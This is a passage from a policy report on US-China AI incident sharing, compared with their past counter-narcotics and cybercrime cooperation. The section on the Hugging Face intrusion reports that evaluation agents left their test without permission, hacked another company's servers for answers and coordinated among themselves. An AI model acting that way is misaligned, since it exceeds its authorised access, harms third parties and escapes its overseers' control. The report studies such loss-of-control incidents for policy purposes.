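Michael O'Hanlon, the other American essayist, agreed that sharing information on dangerous actors made sense but asked whether it would be enough. He expected such efforts to work only if the major powers acted with a shared purpose instead of using the new technologies against each other. He ended by urging China and Taiwan to find an arrangement that both could accept within most readers' lifetimes. His reasoning seriously challenges Zheng's view that the two countries can keep this subject apart from their larger rivalry. Elmgren and Koh recall that China broke off several military dialogues over the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives.

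Qi was more hopeful, as long as the two sides chose specific and serious problems, moved in small steps and did not hold back ordinary uses of AI. Misuse reports could meet these conditions more easily than joint limits on models. But Qi questioned whether the culprit is always a third party. Qi said that companies, researchers and individual developers often "sit at the intersection of state regulation and non-state use", so a report about a criminal may also concern a company or laboratory that the other government cares about. Qi suggested involving such organisations directly, as public health officials do when they watch for disease outbreaks.

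Zheng's main reservation was that cooperation between only two countries would not be enough. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials, whereas AI models are cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use. If the United States and China tightened control of their own systems, criminals could turn to the least regulated ones elsewhere. Zheng therefore wanted the two governments to take their understandings to the United Nations.

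This is a strong objection to relying on the two countries for prevention, but it matters less for sharing information, since a report about a scam compound can lead to arrests even if no third government sees it. The United States has also shown little interest in wider rules. In September 2026 it asked the G20 not to write rules on AI, six days before the news that it would raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

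Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue, gave the strongest endorsement of work on misuse, calling it "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". Xiao's proposed measures against misuse include a list of protected infrastructure, compatible watermarks for AI-generated content and joint work against fraud, but no exchange of individual cases. Xiao mentions incident reporting under malfunctions instead, and suggests that AI's effects on children and jobs may be the least politically sensitive subject for the two governments. But those effects build up gradually and would seldom produce an incident to report.

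### The intrusion into Hugging Face

*Loss of control* is the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. Some Americans think it is a better common cause than misuse. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe making this case to Chinese researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. They wrote that working together on such risks was "not a concession", the same words Qi had used about misuse. Both countries also have an interest in keeping control of their AI systems, so a common interest cannot be what sets misuse apart.

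The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best public case for comparing non-state misuse with other AI incidents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were struggling with the test got onto the internet without permission and searched other companies' systems for answers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents found working login details for Hugging Face on 10 July, and two days later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that the attack on the company lasted six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages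 and files on a message board they had made.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen a large and skilled attack that probably led back to American computers, and for about ten days nobody at OpenAI could have explained it. Xiao warns that a distrustful government might mistake such a failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt American warning would have been far more useful than a report about dating apps, but it would have needed a fast communication channel. According to Elmgren and Koh, the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The agents took about that long to spread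 through Hugging Face's servers.

In that situation, Washington would have had a strong reason to speak up: to avoid retaliation. Loss-of-control incidents are therefore hardest to share when the harm stays within the country, because the government would expose a failure by one of its leading companies and get little in return. Once the harm reaches the rival, keeping quiet may be more dangerous than sharing. Beijing might still not believe the explanation, since a government whose hackers had been caught could give the same one.

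Telling Beijing early about the Hugging Face breach would have been very embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier and that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. An early message would also have confirmed that an unreleased American model could find and combine previously unknown security flaws, which any rival's intelligence service would like to know. Yet OpenAI published all this itself about five weeks after it admitted responsibility. It may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had already gone public. Even so, a government that kept such an incident secret from its rival might protect the information for only a few weeks.

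Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026) concluded in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself. Xiao took the episode as a sign that international cooperation is important when AI fails.

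The facts support Sherman's conclusion better than Xiao's. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so nobody in China had to help or even know about it. The case also raises a problem for Chan's common guidelines, because if GLM-5.2 had refused the same requests as the commercial models, the defenders might have had nothing suitable to use.

### Malfunctions and military use

Most malfunctions are less dramatic, such as a model writing defective code or giving bad advice to the operator of a power station. Siddiqui and colleagues found some of the closest agreement between American and Chinese documents on reliability, which both define in similar terms. Malfunctions may still be harder to report than misuse, because a developer that describes its model's faults gives useful information to its competitors, and the other country may have no urgent need for that information. Siddiqui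 and colleagues recommended that technical standards bodies handle reliability, while governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors.

Incidents in which a government or its armed forces used the AI are the hardest to share. A government that reports its own failed operation admits to it, and reporting the other side's operation is an accusation. The leaders' promises of human control over nuclear weapons and other military decisions were easier to make because neither side had to describe its systems. Even so, an early explanation of a military accident could be the most valuable message for the two governments to share.

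The table compares typical cases, and its ratings are rough.

| Kind of incident | Who is embarrassed | What a report reveals | Who benefits | How urgent a warning is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state misuse | The developer whose safeguards failed, and sometimes the offender's country | The offender's methods and gaps in safeguards | Victims and police in either country | Hours for an attack on infrastructure, weeks for most fraud |
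| Loss of control | The developer and the government that oversees it | Abilities of unreleased models, and faults in training or monitoring | The country under attack, and the reporting country if it fears retaliation | Hours or days |
| Ordinary malfunction | The developer | Defects in a product | Others who use the same product or method | Usually low, but high if the fault affects critical systems |
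| State or military use | The government | Military or intelligence abilities | Both countries, if it prevents a mistaken response | Minutes or hours in a crisis |

Misuse is usually the easiest to report, but the warnings that could prevent a clash between the two countries are more likely to concern runaway agents or military systems. Reports of misuse could still help prepare the channel for those warnings. Elmgren and Koh want it to carry regular non-emergency messages so that it works in an emergency. Criminals misuse AI often enough to supply those messages, while serious losses of control have so far been much rarer. Officials who had exchanged fraud cases for a year would at least know whom to call. Most of those cases would have to be shared as routine messages, because Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that requires "an urgent large-scale response", and few scams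 do.

### Weak safeguards

A misuse report often contains something embarrassing to an AI company, even if nothing in it embarrasses a government. Beijing would have learned from a report on the weapons cell in Yemen, for example, that people building missiles had got useful work out of an American model. Anthropic published the case anyway, which suggests that American developers can tolerate some embarrassment. But they choose which cases to publish, and a government might want to share one that a company had preferred to keep private.

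Whose model the offender used also matters. If American officials reported crimes committed with a DeepSeek or Moonshot model, Beijing might suspect that they were trying to justify a ban. Each country already treats the other's products as a security problem. Xiao notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that Alibaba prohibited its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in it as a backdoor.

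A rival can exploit a weakness as well as criticise it. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended the AI talks in July 2026 as a way to see China's successes and failures. She said that if the United States stayed away, it would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remark gave any Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say as little as possible.

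Misuse reports have an advantage over reports of other AI incidents because they can be useful even when they contain little detail. Police can act on a name and an address without learning how the offender got past a model's restrictions. Without technical details, a warning about a runaway agent might calm the other government, but it would not help anyone stop the agent.

### How ambitious the talks should be

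Some American politicians doubt that talks with Beijing on AI are worth having. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Views did not follow party lines, as Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to talks but wanted details, and the Republican James Lankford supported them. Blumenthal's concern about theft applies more to joint testing of models than to a report about a fraud ring, from which a Chinese company could learn little. His doubt about Beijing's good faith applies to both, since a partner may ignore a report or warn the suspect.

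Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former State Department diplomat, support talks but want them to remain modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (July 2026), they proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would bargain or make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed the word "parallel" for this from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They partly blamed the disappointing 2024 Geneva meeting on the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

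Their July agenda says little about incidents. It suggests that the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings about "an extraordinary or urgent development". Their May commentary went further, endorsing Chan's call for "sharing limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". The two positions are compatible, since one country can send a misuse report without asking for anything back. But the July agenda is mainly about testing and safeguards, and governments could follow it for years without discussing criminal misuse.

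The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought that the dialogue could go further and set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines for several dangers, including theft of models and use by non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote both men, thought that red lines would have to wait until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. They are probably right about the order. Unlike a misuse report, a red line on non-state use would oblige each government to control its own companies and citizens, and the other would want proof that it was doing so.

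The most ambitious proposals have little to do with crime. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to share their worries about loss of control and begin discussing how to slow the development of frontier models. Godek and Elmgren took a middle position the same month in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposing a permanent body to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification and review incidents afterwards. They modelled it on the two militaries' agreement to consult about safety at sea, and argued that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Misuse could meet the last two requirements if each government had cases the other wanted to know about.

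In November, Bessent described something close to the modest plan, with an alert channel added and no red lines. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also told his audience he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Reciprocity could become a problem for misuse reports, because Washington would probably have to send many of the early ones and then judge Beijing by what its police did with them.

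## What did counter-narcotics cooperation exchange, and why did it stop and restart?

For years, American investigators have sent Chinese police information on drug cases and waited to see whether arrests followed. Many of the most important cases concerned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller and traffickers sell as a street drug. Chinese police acted on some of the tips, but they stopped cooperating altogether for more than a year after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

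### Drugs, ingredients and lists

A *precursor chemical* is an ingredient used to make a drug. *Scheduling* a substance means putting it on an official list that restricts or bans trade in it. Governments can schedule fentanyl fairly easily, but many of its precursors are harder to schedule because they are also used to make medicines, pesticides and plastics.

Chinese sellers once supplied finished fentanyl by post. They accounted for 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. When China placed one version of the drug under legal control, chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the new version legally. Xi promised Trump in December 2018 that China would close this gap, and from 1 May 2019 it controlled fentanyl-type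 drugs as a class, defined by their chemical structure.

Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States almost ceased, but Mexican cartels took over production and bought their precursors largely from China. *US-China fentanyl cooperation yields benefits* (Nepal News, 2025) describes research from the Peterson Institute for International Economics that associated China's class control of fentanyl drugs with about 25 per cent fewer American overdose deaths over a limited period. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that retail prices rose only until production moved to Mexico.

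The class control was a regulation, and China could have adopted it without exchanging case information. But it made American tips more useful, because a seller the Americans reported was now more likely to have broken Chinese law.

### The Xingtai case

The best-documented exchange began when a defendant cooperating with Homeland Security investigators in New Orleans told them how to contact someone in China who had sold him drugs. AP reported that the seller went by "Diana" online. In September 2017 the Americans passed the name and contact details to the Narcotics Control Bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, and the two sides agreed to investigate together.

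Chinese police matched the details to an employee of a biochemical company in Xingtai, in northern China. From there they traced the company's supplier, Liu Yong, who had opened a fentanyl laboratory in another province that May. On 6 November the Americans wired a payment to the company, and Chinese police began their raids. Inquirer News' *9 sentenced in China for fentanyl production, trafficking* (2019) gives this sequence, mostly in the words of Austin Moore, then the Homeland Security attaché in China.

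The police arrested more than 20 people and seized 11.9 kilograms of fentanyl and 19.1 kilograms of other drugs. Two years later, in November 2019, a court in Xingtai sentenced nine of those arrested. Liu received a suspended death sentence, which Chinese courts almost always commute to life in prison, and two others received life terms.

China also gave information to the United States. According to Moore, Chinese police identified more than 50 people in the United States who had tried to buy from the ring. Those leads prompted more than 25 American investigations and, by the time of the verdict, three major arrests. A Chinese official described the same leads as information on more than 50 suspicious parcels.

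The Americans had given China a contact and a payment, and received a list of probable customers. Neither side had to reveal much about its methods, because the informant was already facing charges and the Chinese could find the buyers through the company's own business.

The public never learned the full extent of the network. Researchers at C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit networks, searched company registers and old web pages for the phone numbers and email addresses the dealers had used. Their report, *Tweaking the Record* (Pauley, Cook and Lohmuller, 2020), identified several related companies and social media accounts that the arrest and sentencing reports had left out. Two companies it tied to the ring were still registered as operating. Chinese police may have told the Americans about these companies privately, but outsiders cannot check. Chinese officials also said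 they were pursuing two other networks using American information, but declined to discuss them.

Politics affected how the two governments presented even this success. ARY News' *In joint case with US, China jails nine fentanyl smugglers* pointed out that China invited foreign reporters to the verdict when the two countries seemed close to an interim trade deal. Yu Haibin, a senior Chinese narcotics official, told the reporters that drug crime "should not be related with the trade war or other political reasons".

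Most exchanges were more routine. The Congressional Research Service (2022) cites testimony from 2020 that American customs officers regularly gave Chinese police and customs officials information to help identify suspicious shipments. China's postal service sent its American counterpart electronic data on parcels before they arrived. The two countries have had a formal mechanism for exchanging drug intelligence since 2002, but it did not hold its eleventh meeting until February 2026, an average of less than one meeting every two years.

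### August 2022

On 5 August 2022, China's Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The list, published as *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. The other four measures suspended cooperation on:

- the repatriation of illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal matters
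- transnational crime
- counter-narcotics

A report about a fraud ring that used an AI model would have counted as cooperation on transnational crime, and a request for evidence against the ring's members would have counted as legal assistance. The announcement would therefore have blocked both.

Huang Jin, deputy head of the China Law Society, defended the decision in remarks quoted by China Daily, saying that the cooperation was based on memorandums rather than treaties and that Pelosi had undermined its basis. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the mutual legal assistance agreement that the two governments signed in 2000, but they suggest how Beijing might regard the AI incident channel, which so far is based on matching lists of summit results.

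Cooperation may already have been failing before the visit. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies drug markets and organised crime, argued in congressional testimony published by the Brookings Institution (2024) that Beijing had expected its 2019 class control to be rewarded with lower tariffs from Trump and less strategic competition from Biden. In her account, it received neither and had lost interest in meaningful cooperation by the end of 2021. She concluded that China treats help against crime as a strategic tool, offering it to countries with which it wants good relations and withholding it from others. In a later Brookings Institution interview, she said that China had followed "its standard script" in 2022.

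### The restart and its price

Biden and Xi agreed to resume counter-narcotics cooperation when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to Felbab-Brown, China changed its mind mainly because it wanted to stabilise relations with Washington, but also because of American pressure. In the months before the summit, the United States had started a global coalition against synthetic drugs, which nearly 100 countries joined without China. The United States had also put China on its annual list of major drug-producing or transit countries and charged Chinese companies with knowingly selling unscheduled precursors to cartels.

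The United States also made a concession on a separate issue to obtain police cooperation that both governments described as good in itself. It lifted sanctions on a Chinese forensic science institute that it had accused of complicity in human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

A counter-narcotics working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. At the meeting, China agreed to control exports of pill presses and to cooperate against money laundering, both of which it had resisted for years. According to a Chinese government white paper, the two sides had exchanged information more than 100 times by March 2025. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, warns that American accounts give too little detail to confirm how much these exchanges achieved.

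Liu describes a case that offers firmer evidence. In November 2024, American prosecutors announced charges against the chemical company Hubei Aoks and several of its employees. They added that China's police ministry had told them of arrests in China and the company's dissolution.

Trump preferred tariffs, and in February 2025 he imposed an additional 10 per cent duty on Chinese goods on the grounds that Beijing was failing to stop the suppliers. He later raised it to 20 per cent. China said that the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation. After meeting Xi in Busan that October, Trump halved the duty in return for what Club of Mozambique (2025) called a new "consensus" on fentanyl. About ten days later, China began requiring licences for exports of 13 precursors to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

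Liu and the Congressional Research Service supply most of the dates in the table below, which follow high-level diplomacy closely.

| Date | Political setting | China's step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Trade dispute, after Xi's promise to Trump | Controlled fentanyl-type drugs as a class |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Suspended all four forms of law-enforcement cooperation |
| November 2023 | Biden-Xi summit, and the end of American sanctions on the forensic institute | Resumed counter-narcotics cooperation |
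| November 2025 | Trump-Xi meeting in Busan, and the halving of the fentanyl tariff | Required licences to export 13 precursors to North America |
| May 2026 | Trump's visit to Beijing | Added three precursors to that list |
| September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington | Added more chemicals and issued sentencing guidelines for fentanyl crimes |

The pattern fits Felbab-Brown's argument, although not every step coincided with a summit. China scheduled seven substances in September 2024 and two more precursors in July 2025, when the tariff was still 20 per cent. It also continued to cooperate after the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariffs in February 2026. Tariffs may have helped produce the November 2025 bargain, but they can't be the only reason Chinese police kept acting on American tips.

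### The arrests of 2026

The most recent large case became public on 9 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit. A grand jury in Texas had charged two Chinese citizens, surnamed Xing and Song, with supplying synthetic drugs to two Americans. Prosecutors allege that the Americans dissolved the drugs, soaked sheets of paper in the liquid and had the paper delivered to prisoners around the country.

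American officials had sent China information on Xing and Song in early May. Chinese police found a link to a case they were already investigating and merged the two. In mid-August, about three months after the tip, they arrested 21 people, including both suspects, in Hebei province and elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

The two governments described the case differently. *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China as Homeland Security Task Force Works* (2026), an announcement by the US Drug Enforcement Administration, reports that Chinese police seized 475 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoids, which are drugs that imitate cannabis, and shut four illegal factories. It presents the Chinese dealers as exporters of drugs. China's police ministry instead mentioned "a batch" of precursor chemicals that were not on any control list.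 In its account, the dealers exported such chemicals and the Americans used them to make the drugs in the United States. The difference did not prevent the arrests, which shows that each government can cooperate on a case while telling the public that the other country was the source of the trouble.

The DEA credited a working group that the FBI and the Chinese police ministry had set up in January 2026, separate from the 2024 group. Several smaller cases preceded this one. In April, raids in two Chinese provinces and two American states led to five arrests, three of them in the United States. In February, police in Tianjin arrested a man using American information. China Daily's *FBI, Chinese police bust synthetic drug traffickers* (2026) describes both cases. It also reports that in February 2025, the month of the first fentanyl tariff, a DEA tip led Chinese authorities to a ship carrying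 nearly five tonnes of methamphetamine.

Another case took much longer. In 2023 the DEA told Chinese police about a suspicious trade in chemicals. In August 2026 a court in Wuhan sentenced a father to six years in prison and his son to five and a half. They had organised the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled substances for about 1.69 million yuan. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) does not say why the case took three years or whether the tip arrived during the suspension.

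*Crackdown on cross-border drug crimes intensified* (Yang, 2026) reports that China's police ministry counted 29 criminal cases and 157 arrests over illegal cross-border sales of drug-making chemicals between the start of 2025 and May 2026. The ministry also counted 27.7 tonnes of seized precursors that were not on a control list. It did not say how many of the cases had started with foreign information, so the figures measure Chinese enforcement better than they measure cooperation.

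### Unanswered leads

American officials have often complained that China did not act on what they sent. The White House drug office (ONDCP) says it obtained a promise from China in September 2019 to respond rapidly to investigative leads. Two years later, a commission that advises Congress on China found that meetings and information sharing had improved and helped break up "a few illicit fentanyl networks", but that Chinese authorities had been less helpful with money laundering, joint operations, inspections and requests for legal assistance, The Hill reported.

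Cooperation was particularly weak on money laundering. American agencies could see little of China's banking system, although Chinese money launderers had become the cartels' preferred partners. Tracing a cartel's profits would require much more of China than the one payment the two sides had to arrange in the Xingtai case, because Chinese banks would have to open their customers' records.

The most serious accusation came in April 2024 from a select committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), which said that Chinese security services had failed to cooperate and, when asked for help, had even notified the targets of American investigations. The committee was strongly critical of Beijing, and its claim doesn't show how often this happened. Still, an investigator who believes the claim might reasonably withhold any tip that names a suspect, even though police often can't use a tip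 without a name.

Chinese officials respond that the problem is American demand for drugs. Yu, the narcotics official at the Xingtai verdict, called it "irresponsible" to trace the opioid crisis to Chinese supply. China has also argued that it cannot prosecute people for selling chemicals that are not on a control list. This legal difficulty may be real. In her part of *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China* (Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues, 2025), Felbab-Brown explains that China lacks some of the conspiracy and racketeering laws that American prosecutors use against suppliers. But in her 2024 testimony she found the argument unconvincing from a state with such extensive powers of policing and surveillance. The 2026 arrests support her, since the chemicals in the Hebei case were unlisted by the ministry's own account.

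The United States is also partly to blame for weak contacts. The DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, reportedly to save resources, just as cooperation was recovering. It kept its offices in Beijing and Hong Kong.

### The fall in deaths

Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed 77,695 Americans in the year to June 2023 and about 37,393 in 2025, a fall of 52 per cent. If cooperation with China caused even a small part of that decline, it would be among the most valuable things the two governments have done together.

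The main evidence for a Chinese role comes from *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). It found that the purity of seized fentanyl and the number of seizures both fell, while Reddit users complained more about shortages. Deaths dropped at about the same time in Canada and the United States, although the two countries had very different drug policies. Because the illicit supply in both countries depended on Chinese precursors, the paper suggested that Chinese government action might have disrupted it.

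Supply seems to have tightened in mid- or late 2023, while counter-narcotics cooperation was still suspended, so it is hard to credit the exchange of information. Prescott, who took part in the Biden administration's deliberations, argues in *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't* (2026) that months of diplomacy had begun to work before the leaders met. Felbab-Brown told Congress that China had deliberately neglected enforcement for about a year and a half after August 2022. These accounts can't both be entirely right. Even if Prescott's is, the diplomacy worked by pressing Beijing to police its chemical industry, since the working group through which the two sides exchanged leads did not meet until January 2024.

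Other researchers think that supply is only part of the explanation. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, whose argument the Cato Institute summarises, see the fall in deaths partly as a return to a long-term trend after an exceptional rise during the pandemic, when many of the people at greatest risk may also have died. Wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, probably helped too. Liu seems right to conclude that Chinese controls may have contributed, but that nobody has established that they reduced American deaths.

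Felbab-Brown advised Congress in 2024 not to judge cooperation by overdose deaths, because traffickers hold stocks and can find other suppliers. She suggested watching whether China responded to American intelligence, shared its own, and arrested and prosecuted people. Similar measures would also be a better test of cooperation on AI misuse reports than fraud losses, which could rise for many reasons even while the two police forces were working well together.

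### From chemicals to prompts

Drug investigators have two advantages that AI investigators lack. First, they can seize physical evidence, which a laboratory in either country can test with the same result. A prompt is text in a company's records, and Chinese police who received a copy would have to trust that the company had not altered it. Second, the two countries share lists of controlled substances, while no treaty lists forbidden prompts. United Nations conventions control more than 30 fentanyl-related substances, including precursors, and by mid-2025 China had scheduled every fentanyl precursor on the international list.

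The lack of a list matters less for ordinary crimes such as fraud and extortion, which are illegal in both countries whatever tools the offender used. It would matter much more for a suspicious series of questions about viruses, which may be innocent, as may an order for an unscheduled precursor. China declined for years to act against sellers of such chemicals.

China also resisted "know your customer" rules, which would require chemical companies to check who was buying from them. In 2022 its ambassador in Washington said such a protocol "far exceeds U.N. obligations", VOA reported. It may be easier to persuade AI companies to check their customers, at least in China, where real-name registration is already the norm.

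The kind of tip used in the Xingtai case would work well for AI misuse too. The Xingtai tip contained a name and contact details, which AI companies often have. American agents could also pose as scam victims, much as they posed as customers of the drug ring. But they would have to work faster than the roughly two months Xingtai took from tip to raid, because a fraud ring can replace its accounts in an afternoon.

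The balance of bargaining power would also be different. Few people in China saw opioid abuse as a serious problem there, so Beijing was helping with an American crisis and expected something in return. AI misuse harms Chinese companies too, as the Changsha case showed, so Beijing would lose something by ending an exchange of cases. This might make it hesitate to suspend cooperation again, though when it did so in 2022 it also gave up American help in catching its own fugitives.

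Officials could try to protect the AI incident channel by sending misuse reports through the police working groups instead. A dispute over crime would then be less likely to shut down the channel that the two governments need if an AI agent gets out of control. A dispute over Taiwan might still shut down both, since Beijing cut off its police and military contacts with Washington on the same day in 2022.

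## What happened when the two countries worked together on cybercrime and online fraud?

Cybercrime has been a harder subject than drugs for the two governments, because American officials blamed the Chinese state for much of the hacking they wanted Beijing to stop. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing American companies' secrets, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. Sixteen months later the two presidents agreed on a new arrangement with a hotline, regular meetings of ministers and rules for asking each other for help. It was more detailed than anything the governments have published about the AI incident channel, but the ministers stopped meeting after about two years. Work against online fraud has produced more arrests. In April 2026 American and Chinese police both took part in an operation against scam centres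 in Dubai that led to 276 arrests.

### The agreement of September 2015

President Barack Obama and Xi announced the agreement in Washington on 25 September 2015. Its best-known part was a promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as hacking into a defence ministry. According to VOA (2016), a senior American official said Beijing had agreed after the United States threatened a "significant sanctions package".

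The presidents also agreed on how to deal with private criminals, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). Each side would answer requests for information promptly, investigate cybercrime from its territory, collect electronic evidence and tell the other what it had found, as far as its laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well both sides had answered. The Chinese delegation would include the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service that American officials suspected of one of that year's most damaging computer break-ins.

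Lynch and Johnson, in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, described the hotline as a way to deal with urgent problems that officials had not managed to resolve otherwise. For example, if Chinese police ignored an American request, someone more senior could call about it. As Bessent described it in November 2026, the AI incident channel would instead carry the first alert.

### What the police exchanged

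The ministers first met in Washington on 1 December 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should reply. They also reviewed progress on cases they had discussed in September, and chose to work together on fraud, child exploitation, theft of trade secrets and terrorists' use of technology. In April 2016, officials worked through hypothetical incidents together to learn how each other's agencies operated.

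At a second meeting, in Beijing in June 2016, the two sides settled the hotline's procedures and agreed to exchange samples of malicious software regularly. They also decided to draw up a plan against business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier and ask a company to send money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) gives the full list. The practical arrangements were still very basic. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials counted some temporary email addresses among their main achievements.

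The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) reports that Chinese participants in unofficial talks in Beijing in January 2017 said the email address had handled more than 2,000 incidents. That is more than 60 a week if the address opened in June 2016, when officials announced it. Most involved counterfeit websites, security flaws in real ones, and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

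The figure comes from only one side and does not show how many sites were closed or computers repaired. But this was sensible information for two governments that distrusted each other to exchange. An internet company can take down a fake bank website without knowing who built it, so the governments did not have to agree on who was responsible before acting.

Much less is public about the hotline. Segal writes in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that China's Ministry of Public Security reported it running in August 2016, eleven months after the presidents promised it. That December the ministers agreed to "continue to use the hotline" and to review its use routinely, so officials had presumably used it by then, if only for tests. The number of calls has never become public.

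The December meeting was the third, and it produced the most practical plans. The two sides planned to keep a status report on their shared cases, exchange the internet addresses that attackers were using and tell each other whether the information had helped, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). Such feedback would also have helped with the unanswered drug tips. The ministers also wanted technology companies from both countries to join a discussion in 2017. They recommended meeting once a year from then on, although the presidents had promised two meetings a year.

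### How the dialogue lapsed

Trump and Xi reorganised the talks in April 2017. The new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue met on 4 October 2017, and cybercrime was now one topic alongside drugs, fugitives and the deportation of Chinese citizens. Both sides said that the 2015 terms were still valid and that they would keep the hotline. They hoped to make enough progress to hold another meeting in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017).

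No second meeting followed. The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) described how the trade war, American sanctions over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons and an arms sale to Taiwan had disrupted contacts of all kinds. China had just pulled out of separate talks between foreign and defence ministers. The article gives no sign that the police had quarrelled over a case. Cybercrime cooperation depended on annual meetings of senior politicians, which stopped. In 2022 Beijing suspended all cooperation on transnational crime.

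### Did the hacking stop?

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the best measurement of what happened to Chinese hacking. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it saw them break into victims' networks 262 times, 182 times at American organisations and 80 times in 25 other countries. Segal puts the monthly figure at 60 in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years.

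The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, so the agreement cannot have started it. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been a deliberate attempt to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye offered several other causes. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units from 2013, and the United States had indicted the five officers and prepared sanctions. Meanwhile, Xi was bringing the armed forces' hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private profit. The indictment and Xi's reforms both came at about the time the numbers started to fall, so FireEye's figures cannot be used to separate their effects.

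The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only what it found through its own products and investigations, and both it and American officials said the remaining attacks were more focused. Other hackers may have changed targets. Segal cites the Russian company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had risen nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

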